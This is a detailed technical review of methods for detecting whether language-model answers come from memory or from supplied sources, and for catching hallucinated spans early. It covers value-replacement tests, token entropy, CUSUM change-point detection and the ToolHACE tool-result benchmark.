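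The corrected rates still depend on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the dates moved by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved by 120 to 200. A model that sensibly rejects an impossible date might have used the passage if the date had been plausible. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the method partly measures resistance to contradiction, so the smallest change is the best guide to ordinary answers. The rate also rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four.

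In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B's answer included both the false value from the source and the value memorized in training, with a note that the source seemed wrong. The table counts these answers as coming from the context. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

In a second human check, three annotators judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B, and their majority view matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the annotators labeled the answer as memory and the software labeled it as context. Most of these answers repeated the false value while objecting to it.

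### Predicting which claims came from memory

Replacing a value means generating the answer again, so Abbas and colleagues also looked for a signal that could predict the result without doing so. They compared ten methods on the same claims:

| What the method measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the prediction at the disputed number when the passages are removed | 0.79 |
| A similar change over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
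| Effect of removing or isolating passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether the passages entail the claim | 0.51 |
| TrustMargin, which weighs memory against retrieved evidence | 0.46 |

Averaging over a sentence weakens the signal because most of its words look the same whether its date came from memory or a passage. Removing passages one at a time did even worse, which fits the problem with redundant information. Abbas and colleagues also ran ContextCite itself on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random deletions per claim, and it scored 0.507.

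Entailment checks did no better than chance with any of the four entailment models tested. The proposed explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the check always passes. This is correct for ordinary answers, where the passage and the model's memory agree, as in the Berlin example.

It doesn't explain one test, however, which checked claims against the cited passage alone after the passages had been edited. None of the 35 claims from memory had its number in the cited passage, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from context. A good checker should have separated the two groups easily, since even a search for the number would have done so. The entailment model scored 0.532, so it evidently missed contradictory dates. This shows a weakness in the checker but doesn't prove that no comparison of texts could work on the edited passages.

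The score of 0.79 also depends on telling the detector which number to examine. A real detector would have to check every number in the answer and report the most suspicious one. Doing so on Qwen2.5-7B lowered the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.668. Answers contained 3.8 candidate numbers on average, and the detector ranked the right one first in 51% of cases, compared with 26% for guessing. The search covered only numbers, so finding "because" or "Memphis" among all the words of an answer would probably be harder.

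### Knowing a fact and using it

The best signal compares the model's predictions of a number with and without the passages, but nearly all its information comes from the prediction without them. On Qwen2.5-7B, the model's uncertainty about the number scored 0.778 without the passages and 0.501 with them, and the change in uncertainty scored 0.776. The pattern was similar in the other models, except the smallest, which had only six claims from memory.

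The detector is therefore mostly measuring whether the model could have produced the number on its own. That helps, because a model can't recall a fact it doesn't know. But knowing a fact doesn't mean using it. Abbas and colleagues divided the claims from Qwen2.5-7B by whether the model could produce the number without any passages:

| | Followed the edited passage | Kept the original number |
|---|---|---|
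| Model could produce the number alone | 191 | 29 |
| Model could not | 199 | 6 |

Flagging every number that the model knows would catch 29 of the 35 claims from memory, but it would also flag 191 claims that came from the passages. A detector with only this yes-or-no information would have an AUROC of

½ × (1 + 29/35 − 191/390) = 0.67

which accounts for a good part of the 0.776. Among the claims that the model already knew, where a detector of use is most needed, the signal scored only 0.651. Among the others it scored 0.812, though that figure rests on six claims from memory.

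This is what Abbas and colleagues mean when they conclude that the signal shows what information the model had, not what it used. Their conclusion applies to signals from the model's output probabilities. They didn't test attention weights or hidden states.

### When is a flag worth raising?

A detector can rank claims better than chance and still be too inaccurate to use. Suppose that a false flag costs 1, because a reader wastes time checking a sound citation, and that missing a claim from memory costs c. If a share p of the flagged claims really did come from memory, the average gain from each flag is

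p × c − (1 − p) × 1 = p(1 + c) − 1

This is positive only when

p > 1 / (1 + c)

Here p is the detector's precision. If the two errors are equally harmful, c is 1 and precision must exceed 0.5. The highest precision Abbas and colleagues observed was 0.45, on Qwen2.5-14B, so on ASQA flagging did more harm than good on average.

The low precision comes partly from how rare claims from memory are. The result also depends on assuming that a miss and a false flag are equally harmful. At a precision of 0.45, flagging is worthwhile once a miss does about 1.22 times as much harm as a false flag. That seems likely in medicine or law, where a reader may rely on a passage that the model never used. In an ordinary search tool, where the fact is usually right, a miss may do less harm than a false flag.

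Weighting misses more heavily than false flags doesn't make every detector worthwhile. When a miss counted three times as much as a false flag, the best flagging policy reduced the total weighted error by 32% on Qwen2.5-14B, but by less than 8% on each of the other five models and not at all on three of them. At five to one, it reduced the weighted error by 46% on Qwen2.5-14B. Part of that reduction comes from the high share of memory claims, one in five of those scored, because flagging every claim would already have reduced the weighted error by 20%.

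The same rule applies to detectors of invented content, but the costs differ. Missing an invented reason for a late parcel could cost far more than checking one sound sentence if that reason leads a customer to claim compensation.

### Can the probe results and these results both be right?

The probes in AttriWiki reached an F1 of up to 0.96 at telling memory from context, while the best signal here had a mean AUROC of 0.79. These scores aren't comparable because both the measures and the tasks differ. Brink and colleagues read hidden states at names in short completions, whereas Abbas and colleagues read output probabilities at numbers in longer answers.

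More importantly, AttriWiki has no labeled examples in which the model could state a fact without the passage but takes it from the passage. Most of the 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could state without the passage were of this kind, so a probe's high score on AttriWiki doesn't show that it would work on them.

The AttriWiki probe's 87.1% rate of "context" labels when both sources contained the answer is encouragingly close to the result of the value-replacement test, where 191 of 220 known claims (86.8%) followed the passage. But the two tests used different questions, and similar totals don't show that the probe labels individual answers correctly, because a probe that labeled a random 87% of answers "context" would match just as well.

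An experiment that combined the two approaches could settle this. Researchers would record the model's hidden states as it answers from unedited passages, then replace each value in the passages to obtain a label. Using only claims that the model can make without the passages, they would compare the original AttriWiki probe, a probe trained on the new labels, and the change in output probabilities. The test should include names as well as numbers, to suit the AttriWiki probe, and a baseline that uses only the subject's popularity, since models are harder to correct on familiar subjects.

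The false values should be close enough to the true ones to be plausible, but this makes claims from memory rarer. If their share among known claims falls in proportion to the overall rate, collecting 300 claims from memory would take about 4,000 known claims, and only 220 are available now.

Even these labels would be imperfect, because they show which source the model followed when the passage and its memory disagreed, but the hidden states come from a run in which they agreed. A model could recall "Berlin" from memory when the passage agrees and still follow an edited passage that gives another city. Researchers could check for this by shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction during the second run, as Afendulev and colleagues did with simple facts, and testing whether the answer switches.

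If the probes scored about 0.65 on known claims, they would be no better than output probabilities at detecting use. A much higher score, together with answers that switch when the state changes, would be good evidence that hidden states encode which source the model used.

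## How soon after a shift begins can a detector catch it?

Most of the detectors described so far score an answer after the model has finished it. By then, a customer watching the reply appear word by word has already read "storms in Memphis". To stop the reply at "because", a detector would have to score each token as the model writes it and raise an alarm within a word or two, while letting nearly all sound answers through.

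### The first invented token

A model that starts to invent a detail often has many plausible continuations. The order record gives no cause for the delay, so after "because of" the model might write "storms", "customs" or "staff". Token entropy measures this spread:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where the sum covers every token x in the vocabulary. If four tokens have a probability of 0.25 each, H is 1.39. If one token has 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, H is only 0.17. Once the model has written "storms in", the choice of "Memphis" is probably closer to the second case.

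Snel and Oh tested this on RAGTruth by recomputing the probabilities that four open-weight models assigned to the tokens in their own answers. They grouped hallucinated tokens by position within the span and compared each group with non-hallucinated tokens. Entropy and perplexity, which is high when the model wrote an improbable token, each separated the first token of a hallucinated span from non-hallucinated tokens with an AUROC near 0.8. For later tokens in the span, both measures scored barely above 0.5. The pattern held for all four models, and for later spans in an answer as well as the first.

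Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how quickly the uncertainty fades. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long factual answers without a source, and Chakrabarti compared their predictions with those of the 14-billion-parameter version. At the first unsupported claim, the models' entropy jumped, and so did their disagreement with the larger model. The entropy halved within one token, but the disagreement took three to five tokens to halve. So for a few tokens, invented text looks normal by the writing model's own probabilities but not by a stronger model's. This may not help much with the order record, since a stronger model has no more information about the parcel.

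A similar spike appears in models that reason about images. In *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026), entropy jumped by 0.245 on average at the first hallucinated token, compared with 0.012 in a control group, then dropped sharply at the next token.

An AUROC of 0.8 still leaves many mistakes, and Snel and Oh found that it varied widely between answers. Sound phrases can also begin with an uncertain choice. After the parcel's status, the model could have continued with "should arrive", "is now due" or a full stop. Snel and Oh compared invented spans with the opening tokens of sound text, but not with the first tokens of sound phrases later in an answer. Some of the 0.8 may therefore reflect uncertainty at the start of any new phrase, invented or not.

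*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* measured the onset using TinyLlama, a small model separate from the one that wrote the answer. Across 1,136 spans of at least three tokens, TinyLlama's entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 at the onset. The share of words that also occur in the source dropped by 0.12.

Entropy also depends on which model wrote the text. In the paper, hallucinated and sound answers to the same query differed in entropy by 0.295 on average when different models wrote them, but by only 0.090 when the same model wrote both. Differences in style between models can't easily explain the jump at the onset, because it is measured between neighboring tokens in the same answer. But those differences could cause errors in a detector that applies one entropy threshold to every model's answers.

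### Onset as a change-point

Statisticians have long studied a similar problem in factories, where an inspector wants to find out quickly when a machine has gone out of adjustment. Measurements follow one pattern until an unknown moment, the *change-point*, and another afterwards. A good rule raises an alarm soon after the change and rarely before it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies this theory to RAGTruth.

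Itkin, who also wrote *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion*, first modeled the labels as a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance that the next token is hallucinated depends only on whether the current one is. After a faithful token, that chance is 0.004. After a hallucinated token, it is 0.907. The average span length follows from the second number:

1 / (1 − 0.907) ≈ 11 tokens

This is an average over very uneven lengths. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* counted the spans directly and found that about half have five tokens or fewer and 9% have more than 20. Annotators mark whole phrases, and any phrase of several words produces a run of identical labels, so the 0.907 isn't evidence that the model is stuck in an error.

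The standard rule for such problems is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It keeps a running total S of the evidence that a change has happened:

S = max(0, previous S + log[p₁(x) / p₀(x)])

Here x is the set of measurements, or features, for the current token, p₁ is their probability in hallucinated text and p₀ is their probability in faithful text. The increment is positive when the token looks more like hallucinated text. An alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4.6 and the increments in the order example are as follows:

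| Token | Increment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| "14" | −1.0 | 0 |
| "December" | −0.5 | 0 |
| "because" | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| "of" | +2.0 | 3.5 |
| "storms" | +1.8 | 5.3 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the third confabulated token, two tokens after the onset. No single increment was large enough to trigger it. Without the reset to zero, ten sound tokens at −1 each would leave a total of −10, which the next error would have to cancel before it could trigger an alarm. The total was last at zero on "December", which suggests that the error began at "because".

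*Lorden's bound*, from 1971, limits how fast any such rule can be:

average delay ≥ ln γ / D

γ is the average number of faithful tokens between false alarms. D is the average size of the increment on a hallucinated token when p₁ and p₀ are exactly right. To keep false alarms rare, a rule must collect about ln γ of evidence before it fires, and each hallucinated token supplies D on average. Itkin estimated D at 3.5. With one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens, ln γ is 4.6, so the bound is about 1.3 tokens.

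The bound applies only to detectors that use Itkin's features, and it is exact only as γ becomes very large. A second way of estimating D gave 2.8, which raises the bound to 1.6 tokens. Both estimates treat neighboring tokens as independent evidence, but several features are running averages that overlap from one token to the next, so the true limit is probably somewhat higher.

### How quickly the detectors reacted

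Itkin tested several detectors on 2,700 RAGTruth answers, 943 of which contained a hallucination. Each detector used the same 33 features per token, including text statistics (such as whether a word occurs in the source), entailment scores and TinyLlama's log-probabilities. None of the features came from the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers. Itkin set every detector to average one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens.

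| Detector | Average delay among onsets caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| Lorden's bound | 1.3 tokens | n/a |

A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and updates an internal memory at each one. With CUSUM, it was nearly three times as fast as the linear classifier, but it caught fewer onsets. A detector that catches only the most obvious errors can look fast, so Itkin also counted all the tokens left in the answer as the delay for each miss. With misses included, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

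Most of the reduction in delay came from scoring individual tokens better. The slowest and fastest detectors differed by 19.3 tokens. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees, which still score each token separately, cut the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding CUSUM to the trees cut another 4.5. Switching from trees to the recurrent network cut the last 1.9, which is within the statistical noise.

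This makes sense because CUSUM can only add up the scores it receives. A word's absence from the source is weak evidence of invention by itself, since "should" and "arrive" are missing from the order record too. It is much stronger evidence if the word is also a name in a sentence that the source doesn't entail. A linear classifier adds such signals together, whereas trees can learn that a particular combination matters. When the scores separate invented tokens from supported ones more clearly, the total reaches the threshold in fewer tokens.

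The same reasoning explains much of the remaining gap from the bound. The recurrent network's score supplied only 0.78 units of evidence per hallucinated token, compared with the 3.5 that the features contain in theory. At that rate, the expected delay is 4.6 / 0.78, or 5.9 tokens. The observed delay was about twice as long. The formula assumes that each token brings independent evidence, but consecutive scores are strongly correlated.

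Recalibrating the scores doesn't help much. If every increment were half as large, the threshold would be half as large too, and the alarms would come at the same tokens. Itkin also had Llama-2-7B answer each question five more times and added a feature for how far the new answers contradicted the original, but this didn't make the detector any faster.

Itkin suggests that features from the writing model's hidden states might separate the two kinds of token better, but the evidence in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* isn't encouraging. On answers from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, linear probes on the models' hidden states scored only 0.54 and 0.57, and adding the hidden states to the 33 features made the detector worse. Obeso and colleagues' entity probes did much better, but on a different task, where the labels marked whether the text was true rather than whether the source supported it.

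Live use would probably lengthen the delays, because some of the recurrent network's features depend on later text, even though the network itself reads only forward. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* computes entailment for a whole sentence and gives every token in it the same score, so in the order example, the score for "because" would already reflect "Memphis". Another feature is the token's position as a fraction of the answer's length, which is unknown until the answer ends.

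Onsets are also hard to locate when a detector can use the whole answer. The main detector in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* processes the answer in both directions and ranks tokens much better than a linear classifier does, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.73. But it placed an onset within three tokens of the true position for only 30% of spans, and 17% of the onsets it reported were correct. The linear classifier found 52% of onsets, and 10% of those it reported were correct.

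*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports a far shorter delay. Its detector, which reads a model's internal activations, crossed its alarm threshold an average of 1.2 tokens after a factual error began. This result is compatible with Lorden's bound because the detector uses different features and targets different errors, such as naming Zurich as the capital of France. A delay is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, since lowering the threshold makes any detector faster.

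### What one false alarm per 100 tokens means

One false alarm per 100 faithful tokens may sound acceptable, but an answer in RAGTruth has about 120 tokens. If each token independently had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm in a completely sound answer would be

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ = 0.70

Real false alarms tend to cluster because the scores change slowly from token to token, so the share of sound answers affected may be lower. But if that share were 70%, a monitor would interrupt about 1,230 of the 1,757 sound answers in Itkin's test set. With the recurrent network and CUSUM, it would catch about 226 of the 943 onsets, so it would interrupt more than five sound answers for each error it caught.

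To interrupt only 1% of sound answers, a monitor could raise at most one false alarm in about 12,000 tokens. Lorden's bound rises only to 2.7 tokens at that rate, because it depends on the logarithm of γ. Itkin didn't test such a strict setting.

Itkin's scoring of the alarms also affects the results. An alarm before the onset counts as a miss, even if it comes on "December", where stopping would be ideal. If the first alarm comes after the onset, it counts as a catch, even if the invented phrase ended long before. This explains why the share of onsets caught by the recurrent network with CUSUM rose from 19% to 32% when Itkin made the threshold stricter, from one false alarm per 50 tokens to one per 200. The stricter threshold prevents some of the early alarms that would otherwise turn catches into misses.

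Random alarms would do fairly well under these rules. In a 120-token answer with an onset halfway through, a monitor that fires at random on 1% of tokens has a 0.55 probability of staying silent for the first 60 tokens and a 0.45 probability of firing at least once in the remaining 60. It therefore catches 25% of onsets by chance, with an average delay of about 27 tokens. Earlier or later onsets would change both numbers, but the linear classifier's results of 31% and 30.8 tokens are uncomfortably close to them. The recurrent network's delay of 11.5 tokens is clearly better than chance in this example, but its 24% catch rate is not.

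De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, propose comparing detectors with random alarms in tests of this kind. They also fix the share of sound answers that may trigger an alarm, which is closer to what a user would notice than a false-alarm rate per token. They tested a different failure with a clear onset, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its length limit.

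With false alarms allowed on 5% of sound answers, a linear probe on Apertus-8B fired before the loop began in 66% of the cases it caught, compared with 25% for random alarms. The median alarm came 172 tokens before the loop on Apertus-8B and 137 tokens before it on Llama-3.1-8B, but 108 tokens after it began on Mistral-7B. Scores for whole answers did not show these differences, since all three probes had an AUROC above 0.99. A rule that flagged an answer only when it hit the length limit also scored above 0.99.

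A warning before the onset would be even more useful for confabulation, since the user would never see the invented words. It may also be harder to achieve, because a loop can build up over hundreds of tokens, whereas the invented "because of storms" directly follows a correctly copied date. De Negri and colleagues leave hallucination to future work.

### Does one error lead to the next?

If one unsupported claim makes further ones more likely, detecting the first one early is more useful. Chakrabarti found that a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported. This increase in likelihood, measured as a ratio, grew with model size, from 1.08 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model, although the larger models made fewer errors overall. The ratio stayed above 1 in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, so the pattern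 doesn't come only from topics the model has no information about. Errors could still cluster because a model has less information about one part of a topic than another.

Correcting the first error is a more direct test. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) collected 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. None of the original answers had corrected itself.

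Substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well as substituting the right one. Of the 97 answers where the model continued after both substitutions, 61% had no later errors after the new wrong fact and 55% had none after the right one, a difference that could easily be chance. When asked the 111 questions again separately, the models answered only two correctly, so they were not justifying mistakes they could otherwise have corrected.

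The drop is hard to interpret because Sadi and colleagues chose answers in which the model had built on its error, so almost any new continuation would tend to contain fewer mistakes. A useful control would be to keep the original wrong fact and sample several new continuations after it. If those also had far fewer errors, the first fact would matter less than the drop suggests.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, intervened on hidden states instead. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts 20 times, and 27 prompts produced both right and wrong completions. For example, the model sometimes correctly named Naypyidaw as the capital of Myanmar and sometimes named Yangon. Akarlar then copied the hidden state at one layer, just after the first generated token, from a wrong run into a right run of the same prompt, or from a right run into a wrong one.

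Inserting a state from a wrong run made a right answer wrong in 87.5% of trials at the most sensitive layer, while inserting a state from a right run corrected a wrong answer in only 33.3% of trials at the layer where this worked best. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that a model starts hallucinating easily and recovers only with difficulty.

Each rate comes from only 24 trials, and picking the best of 28 layers inflates the highest rates. The 87.5% rate fell to between 58% and 67% in a separate test at the same layer. Akarlar also reports that repair needs several steps, on the evidence that copying the state at four steps in a row raised the repair rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. But copying it at a single step reached 29.2% in another test at that layer, so the rise may be noise.

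A larger problem is that the controls measure only how often answers are correct. When the model answered the prompts again, only 10.4% of its answers were correct. A disturbed run may therefore go wrong because the model usually gets these prompts wrong, rather than because errors are especially stable. Akarlar would need to show how often a correct run goes wrong when the model continues it without any copied state.

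In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) offer a theory of why a model might struggle to escape a hallucination. They describe regions of hidden-state space in which each layer pulls the state closer to a default that depends little on the input. Their proof covers how the state changes across layers for a single token, but not how it changes from one token to the next. They also find that the regions separate more clearly for questions with a single answer than for summaries, where they often overlap.

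Chakrabarti, Sadi and colleagues, and Akarlar didn't give the model a source in their experiments. In the order example, the record stays in the context after the model writes "Memphis", so the next sentence can follow it again. Itkin estimates that a hallucinated token in RAGTruth has a 9% chance of being the last in its span. A false start may make the rest of a phrase wrong without affecting the rest of the answer.

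### Finding the way back

Software that ends the reply at the first alarm only has to detect where the invention starts, but software that cuts out the invented phrase and keeps the rest must also detect where the answer returns to the source. Suppose the reply continues, "You can track A-4471 online." A detector with a delay of 11.5 tokens could raise its alarm in that sentence, and a customer-service program might then flag the correct order number. About half of the invented spans have five tokens or fewer, so alarms that come after the span has ended would be common.

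In principle, a second CUSUM could detect when the answer starts following its source again. After an alarm, it would reverse the sign of each increment, so that faithful-looking tokens raised the total, and mark the error as over when the total reached a separate threshold. This adds another delay and another kind of false alarm. A false alarm would make the program pass invented text as sound, and with a long delay the next error might begin before the first rule had restarted.

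Itkin analyzes only the first onset in each answer, but 49% of the hallucinated spans from the four models that Snel and Oh studied come after an earlier one in the same answer. The entropy spike at the start of an invented phrase may have no counterpart at the first word after the phrase. Snel and Oh propose examining the last token of each span, but they haven't done so.

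## Do these detectors work on answers written from tool results?

Most of the scores so far come from answers about news articles, web passages and general knowledge. ToolHACE, a dataset released in October 2026, makes it possible to compare detectors on answers written from tool results. Small text-based detectors do well on it when they train on similar data. Detectors that read a model's internals are much worse at identifying which words are wrong, though part of that gap comes from how the dataset was built and scored.

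### How a tool result differs from a document

An order record gives a late parcel's new delivery date once, whereas a news story about the parcel might repeat the date and describe the delay in several ways. If an answer based on the record wrongly says "15 December", nothing else in the sentence looks odd, so a detector has to compare two digits with a single field. General knowledge doesn't help, because both dates are equally plausible.

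Answers written from tool results also make claims about actions, such as "I've emailed you a new tracking link". A detector can't check that claim against the order record alone. It needs the list of available tools and the log of what they did.

Two detectors tested by Kovács and colleagues did worse on tool output, where typical errors are a wrong file, count, version or status, than on research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia. When prompted to find errors, gpt-oss-120b reached a span F1 of only 33 on tool output, compared with 60 to 67 on the documents. The gap was smaller for the detector they fine-tuned themselves, which scored 72 on tool output and 75 to 87 on the documents.

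### What ToolHACE contains

Ivanov and colleagues built ToolHACE from ToolACE, a collection of 11,300 dialogues in which a model calls tools. It has 48,741 samples, of which 37,135 are for training and 11,606 for testing. Each answer has one of five labels, illustrated here with the order record:

| Label | Meaning | Example | Test samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | faithful and complete | "Order A-4471 is delayed until 14 December." | 5,252 |
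| Answer mismatch | contradicts a value | "It is delayed until 15 December." | 1,196 |
| Overgeneration | adds unsupported content | "It is delayed because of storms in Memphis." | 2,316 |
| Missing tool | claims or offers an action that no available tool can perform | "I can book a courier to collect it." | 1,521 |
| Undergeneration | leaves out something the user asked for | "It is delayed," when the user asked for the new date | 1,321 |

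Undergeneration has no marked spans, and an answer with several kinds of error gets only the main label.

The errors come from three routes:

1. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, edits a correct example. It may change values in the tool result or add an unsupported sentence to the answer.
2. Software edits the tool result directly, swapping in values from similar calls or deleting fields. A smaller model writes the sentences that claim actions.
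3. Four open-weight models with 2 to 26 billion parameters answer real ToolACE requests, which produced 9,163 usable answers. Two other models look for errors, and GPT-4o reviews every answer that both flagged and 15% of their disagreements.

The first two routes often change the tool result but not the answer. In one example, a tool converts a color to red 184, green 147 and blue 115, and the answer repeats those numbers. Software then changes the tool result to 95, 72 and 54, so all three numbers in the answer are now wrong.

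Whether the record or the answer was changed makes no difference for a detector that compares texts, but it matters a great deal for research on a model's internals, because the model that wrote "184" had copied it correctly. To get hidden states or attention weights for such an example, researchers have to run the finished answer through a model again, with the altered record in its context. They then measure how a model processes an existing error, not what happens inside a model as it makes one.

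The labels look reliable. Three judging models checked the test set, and Ivanov and colleagues kept the 90.6% of examples whose labels at least two models accepted. Ten people then reviewed 500 examples. They agreed with 97% of the "correct" and "undergeneration" labels, 96% of the mismatches, 93% of the overgenerations and 90% of the missing-tool labels. These figures may be somewhat high, because reviewing an existing label is easier than assigning a new one.

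Among the answers that models wrote naturally, 2,155 contained an error. About 33% of those errors were omissions, which leave no text for a span detector to flag. Another 30% were additions and 14% were contradictions. The remaining 23% were labeled missing-tool, but the judges' instructions for natural answers defined that label as any factual content the tool result didn't support, so many of these may be ordinary additions.

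### Two shortcuts in the data

In an early version of the dataset, 99% of the missing-tool answers ended with a sentence that began "Would you like". A detector could have recognized these answers from those three words alone. Ivanov and colleagues reworded the endings and added similar offers to correct answers, along with tools that could carry out the offers.

The other shortcut was answer length, described earlier. It affected omissions as well as additions, because answers that left something out were shorter than correct ones. For the omissions, Ivanov and colleagues kept the answer word for word and trimmed the request and the tool result until the answer left nothing out.

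The claimed action is still nearly always in the last sentence, and the prompted detectors are instructed to look there first. The reworded offers in correct answers make position less useful for deciding whether there is an error, but once a detector has judged that there is one, it can still use position to guess where. Testing a detector on the answers alone, without the tool results, would show how much such patterns help, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

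### The scores

The span scores use the strict 0.75 overlap rule described earlier. They cover only answers whose error type the detector identified correctly, so missed errors and false alarms on correct answers don't lower them. Both kinds of mistake do lower the whole-answer scores, which average F1 over correct answers and the three error types with spans. Given the class sizes, a detector that flagged every answer would average about 29.

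| Detector | Trained on | Mismatch | Over-generation | Missing tool | Span average | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | ToolHACE | 71.8 | 83.5 | 81.6 | 79.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | ToolHACE | 67.4 | 82.2 | 78.7 | 76.1 | 93.4 |
| ModernBERT-large | ToolHACE | 59.3 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 64.7 | 93.6 |
| Kimi 2.6 | prompt only | 56.1 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | prompt only | 51.0 | 68.9 | 77.5 | 65.8 | 65.0 |
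| Qwen3.5-2B | artificial tool errors | 57.2 | 30.6 | 53.9 | 47.3 | 56.0 |
| LettuceDetect-large | RAGTruth | 10.7 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 44.2 | 60.3 |
| Probe with hidden states, Llama-3.2-1B | ToolHACE | 17.2 | 44.2 | 44.3 | 35.2 | 89.8 |
| Lookback Lens | news summaries | 0.4 | 43.2 | 61.5 | 35.0 | 48.9 |

The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B has the best span average, at 78.95. Three prompted models, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6, average between 64 and 68, with or without worked examples. The paper's text describes a sharp drop when the prompt includes worked examples, but its table shows changes of at most two points.

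Training on ToolHACE usually helps most with whole answers. In the paper's main comparison, detectors trained on it score 87 or more on the standard test set, while models prompted without worked examples score about 65. Lookback Lens is an exception, as its versions retrained on ToolHACE average only 25 to 28 on whole answers. The other detectors probably gain some of their advantage by learning the dataset's conventions. For example, human reviewers disagreed most about answers that end with an offer of further help, and a prompt without worked examples doesn't show the model how the dataset treats such offers.

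The span score can hide a detector's failures because it leaves out answers whose errors the detector misses. On what the table labels a Russian test set, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B missed many of the errors, and its whole-answer score fell from 95.4 to 46.6. Its span average fell only from 79.0 to 73.8.

### Does attention miss miscopied values?

Lookback Lens, which compares a model's attention to the source with its attention to the answer so far, scored 0.41 on mismatches, 43.21 on overgeneration and 61.47 on missing-tool claims. This may be because a model still attends to a date in the source when it miscopies it, but attends less to the source when it adds a sentence of its own.

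LettuceDetect-large, the text-based token classifier trained on RAGTruth, shows the same pattern even though it doesn't measure attention to the source. It scored 10.7, 55.2 and 66.8. Mismatches are harder for most detectors, partly because they are short. If the wrong value is "15" and a detector marks "15 December", the overlap is 2 characters out of 11 and the prediction fails, whereas a detector that leaves one word off the end of a long invented sentence still passes.

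The type of error a detector catches best also depends on its training data. Qwen3.5-2B did better on mismatches than on additions after training on artificial errors in tool dialogues, but better on additions (54.8) than on mismatches (22.1) after training on RAGTruth.

Retraining on ToolHACE distinguishes between these explanations. LettuceDetect-large, a ModernBERT-large model, scores 10.7 on mismatches, while a ModernBERT-large trained on ToolHACE scores 59.3. Lookback Lens hardly benefits from the same training. Its versions that label single tokens scored below 1 on mismatches afterward, and no version in the paper scored above 5.1. So the lookback ratio seems to carry little information about whether a copied value is right, which fits the earlier point that lookback ratios can look normal while a model copies the wrong part of its source.

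The evidence that attention can be used to detect added content is weaker. Some heads' lookback ratios rise as an answer gets longer, and missing-tool claims come at the end, so a classifier could find them partly by position. A simple control would be to mark the last sentence of every answer and compare the results with the classifier's.

It is also unclear which detector produced the headline scores. The main table lists news summaries as the training data, but in the appendix, the classifiers trained on those summaries scored no more than 4.5 on mismatches, 8.4 on additions and 12.7 on missing-tool claims. The appendix results closest to the headline scores are 0.4, 35.5 and 55.5, from a set of boosted decision trees trained on ToolHACE itself. The headline scores may not, therefore, show that a detector trained on news transfers to tool results.

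### Can a probe detect an error without locating it?

The probes in the comparison are "uncertainty heads", or UHeads. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues designed them for long answers written without a source (*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, 2025). A UHead is a small transformer attached to a language model whose weights stay fixed. For each token, it reads how much every attention head attends to the few tokens before it, usually two to five, along with the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. After the first few words of an answer, those preceding tokens no longer include the tool result, so the probe can pick up signs of uncertainty but has no direct measure of the model's attention to the tool result.

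On ToolHACE, four versions of this probe on Llama-3.2-1B averaged 31 to 35 on spans and 88 to 91 on whole answers. The table lists them with the detectors trained on ToolHACE, which would explain the high whole-answer scores. But the paper doesn't describe their training or define the dagger that marks them in the table, so their training data or procedure may have differed from that of the other detectors.

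These probes are also observers, since Llama-3.2-1B isn't among the models that Ivanov and colleagues name as writers of the answers. Shelmanov and colleagues warn that running text through a model that didn't write it can introduce biases and make detectors worse, and they trained their own probes only on natural answers. The low span scores are therefore weak evidence of what a probe could find in a model that was making the error.

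Model size doesn't explain the gap. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is smaller than Llama-3.2-1B, averaged 76.1 on spans, and ModernBERT-large, with about 0.4 billion parameters, averaged 64.7. But training adapted those models to the task, while a UHead leaves Llama unchanged. A fairer comparison would adapt Llama-3.2-1B the same way and have it label the same answers.

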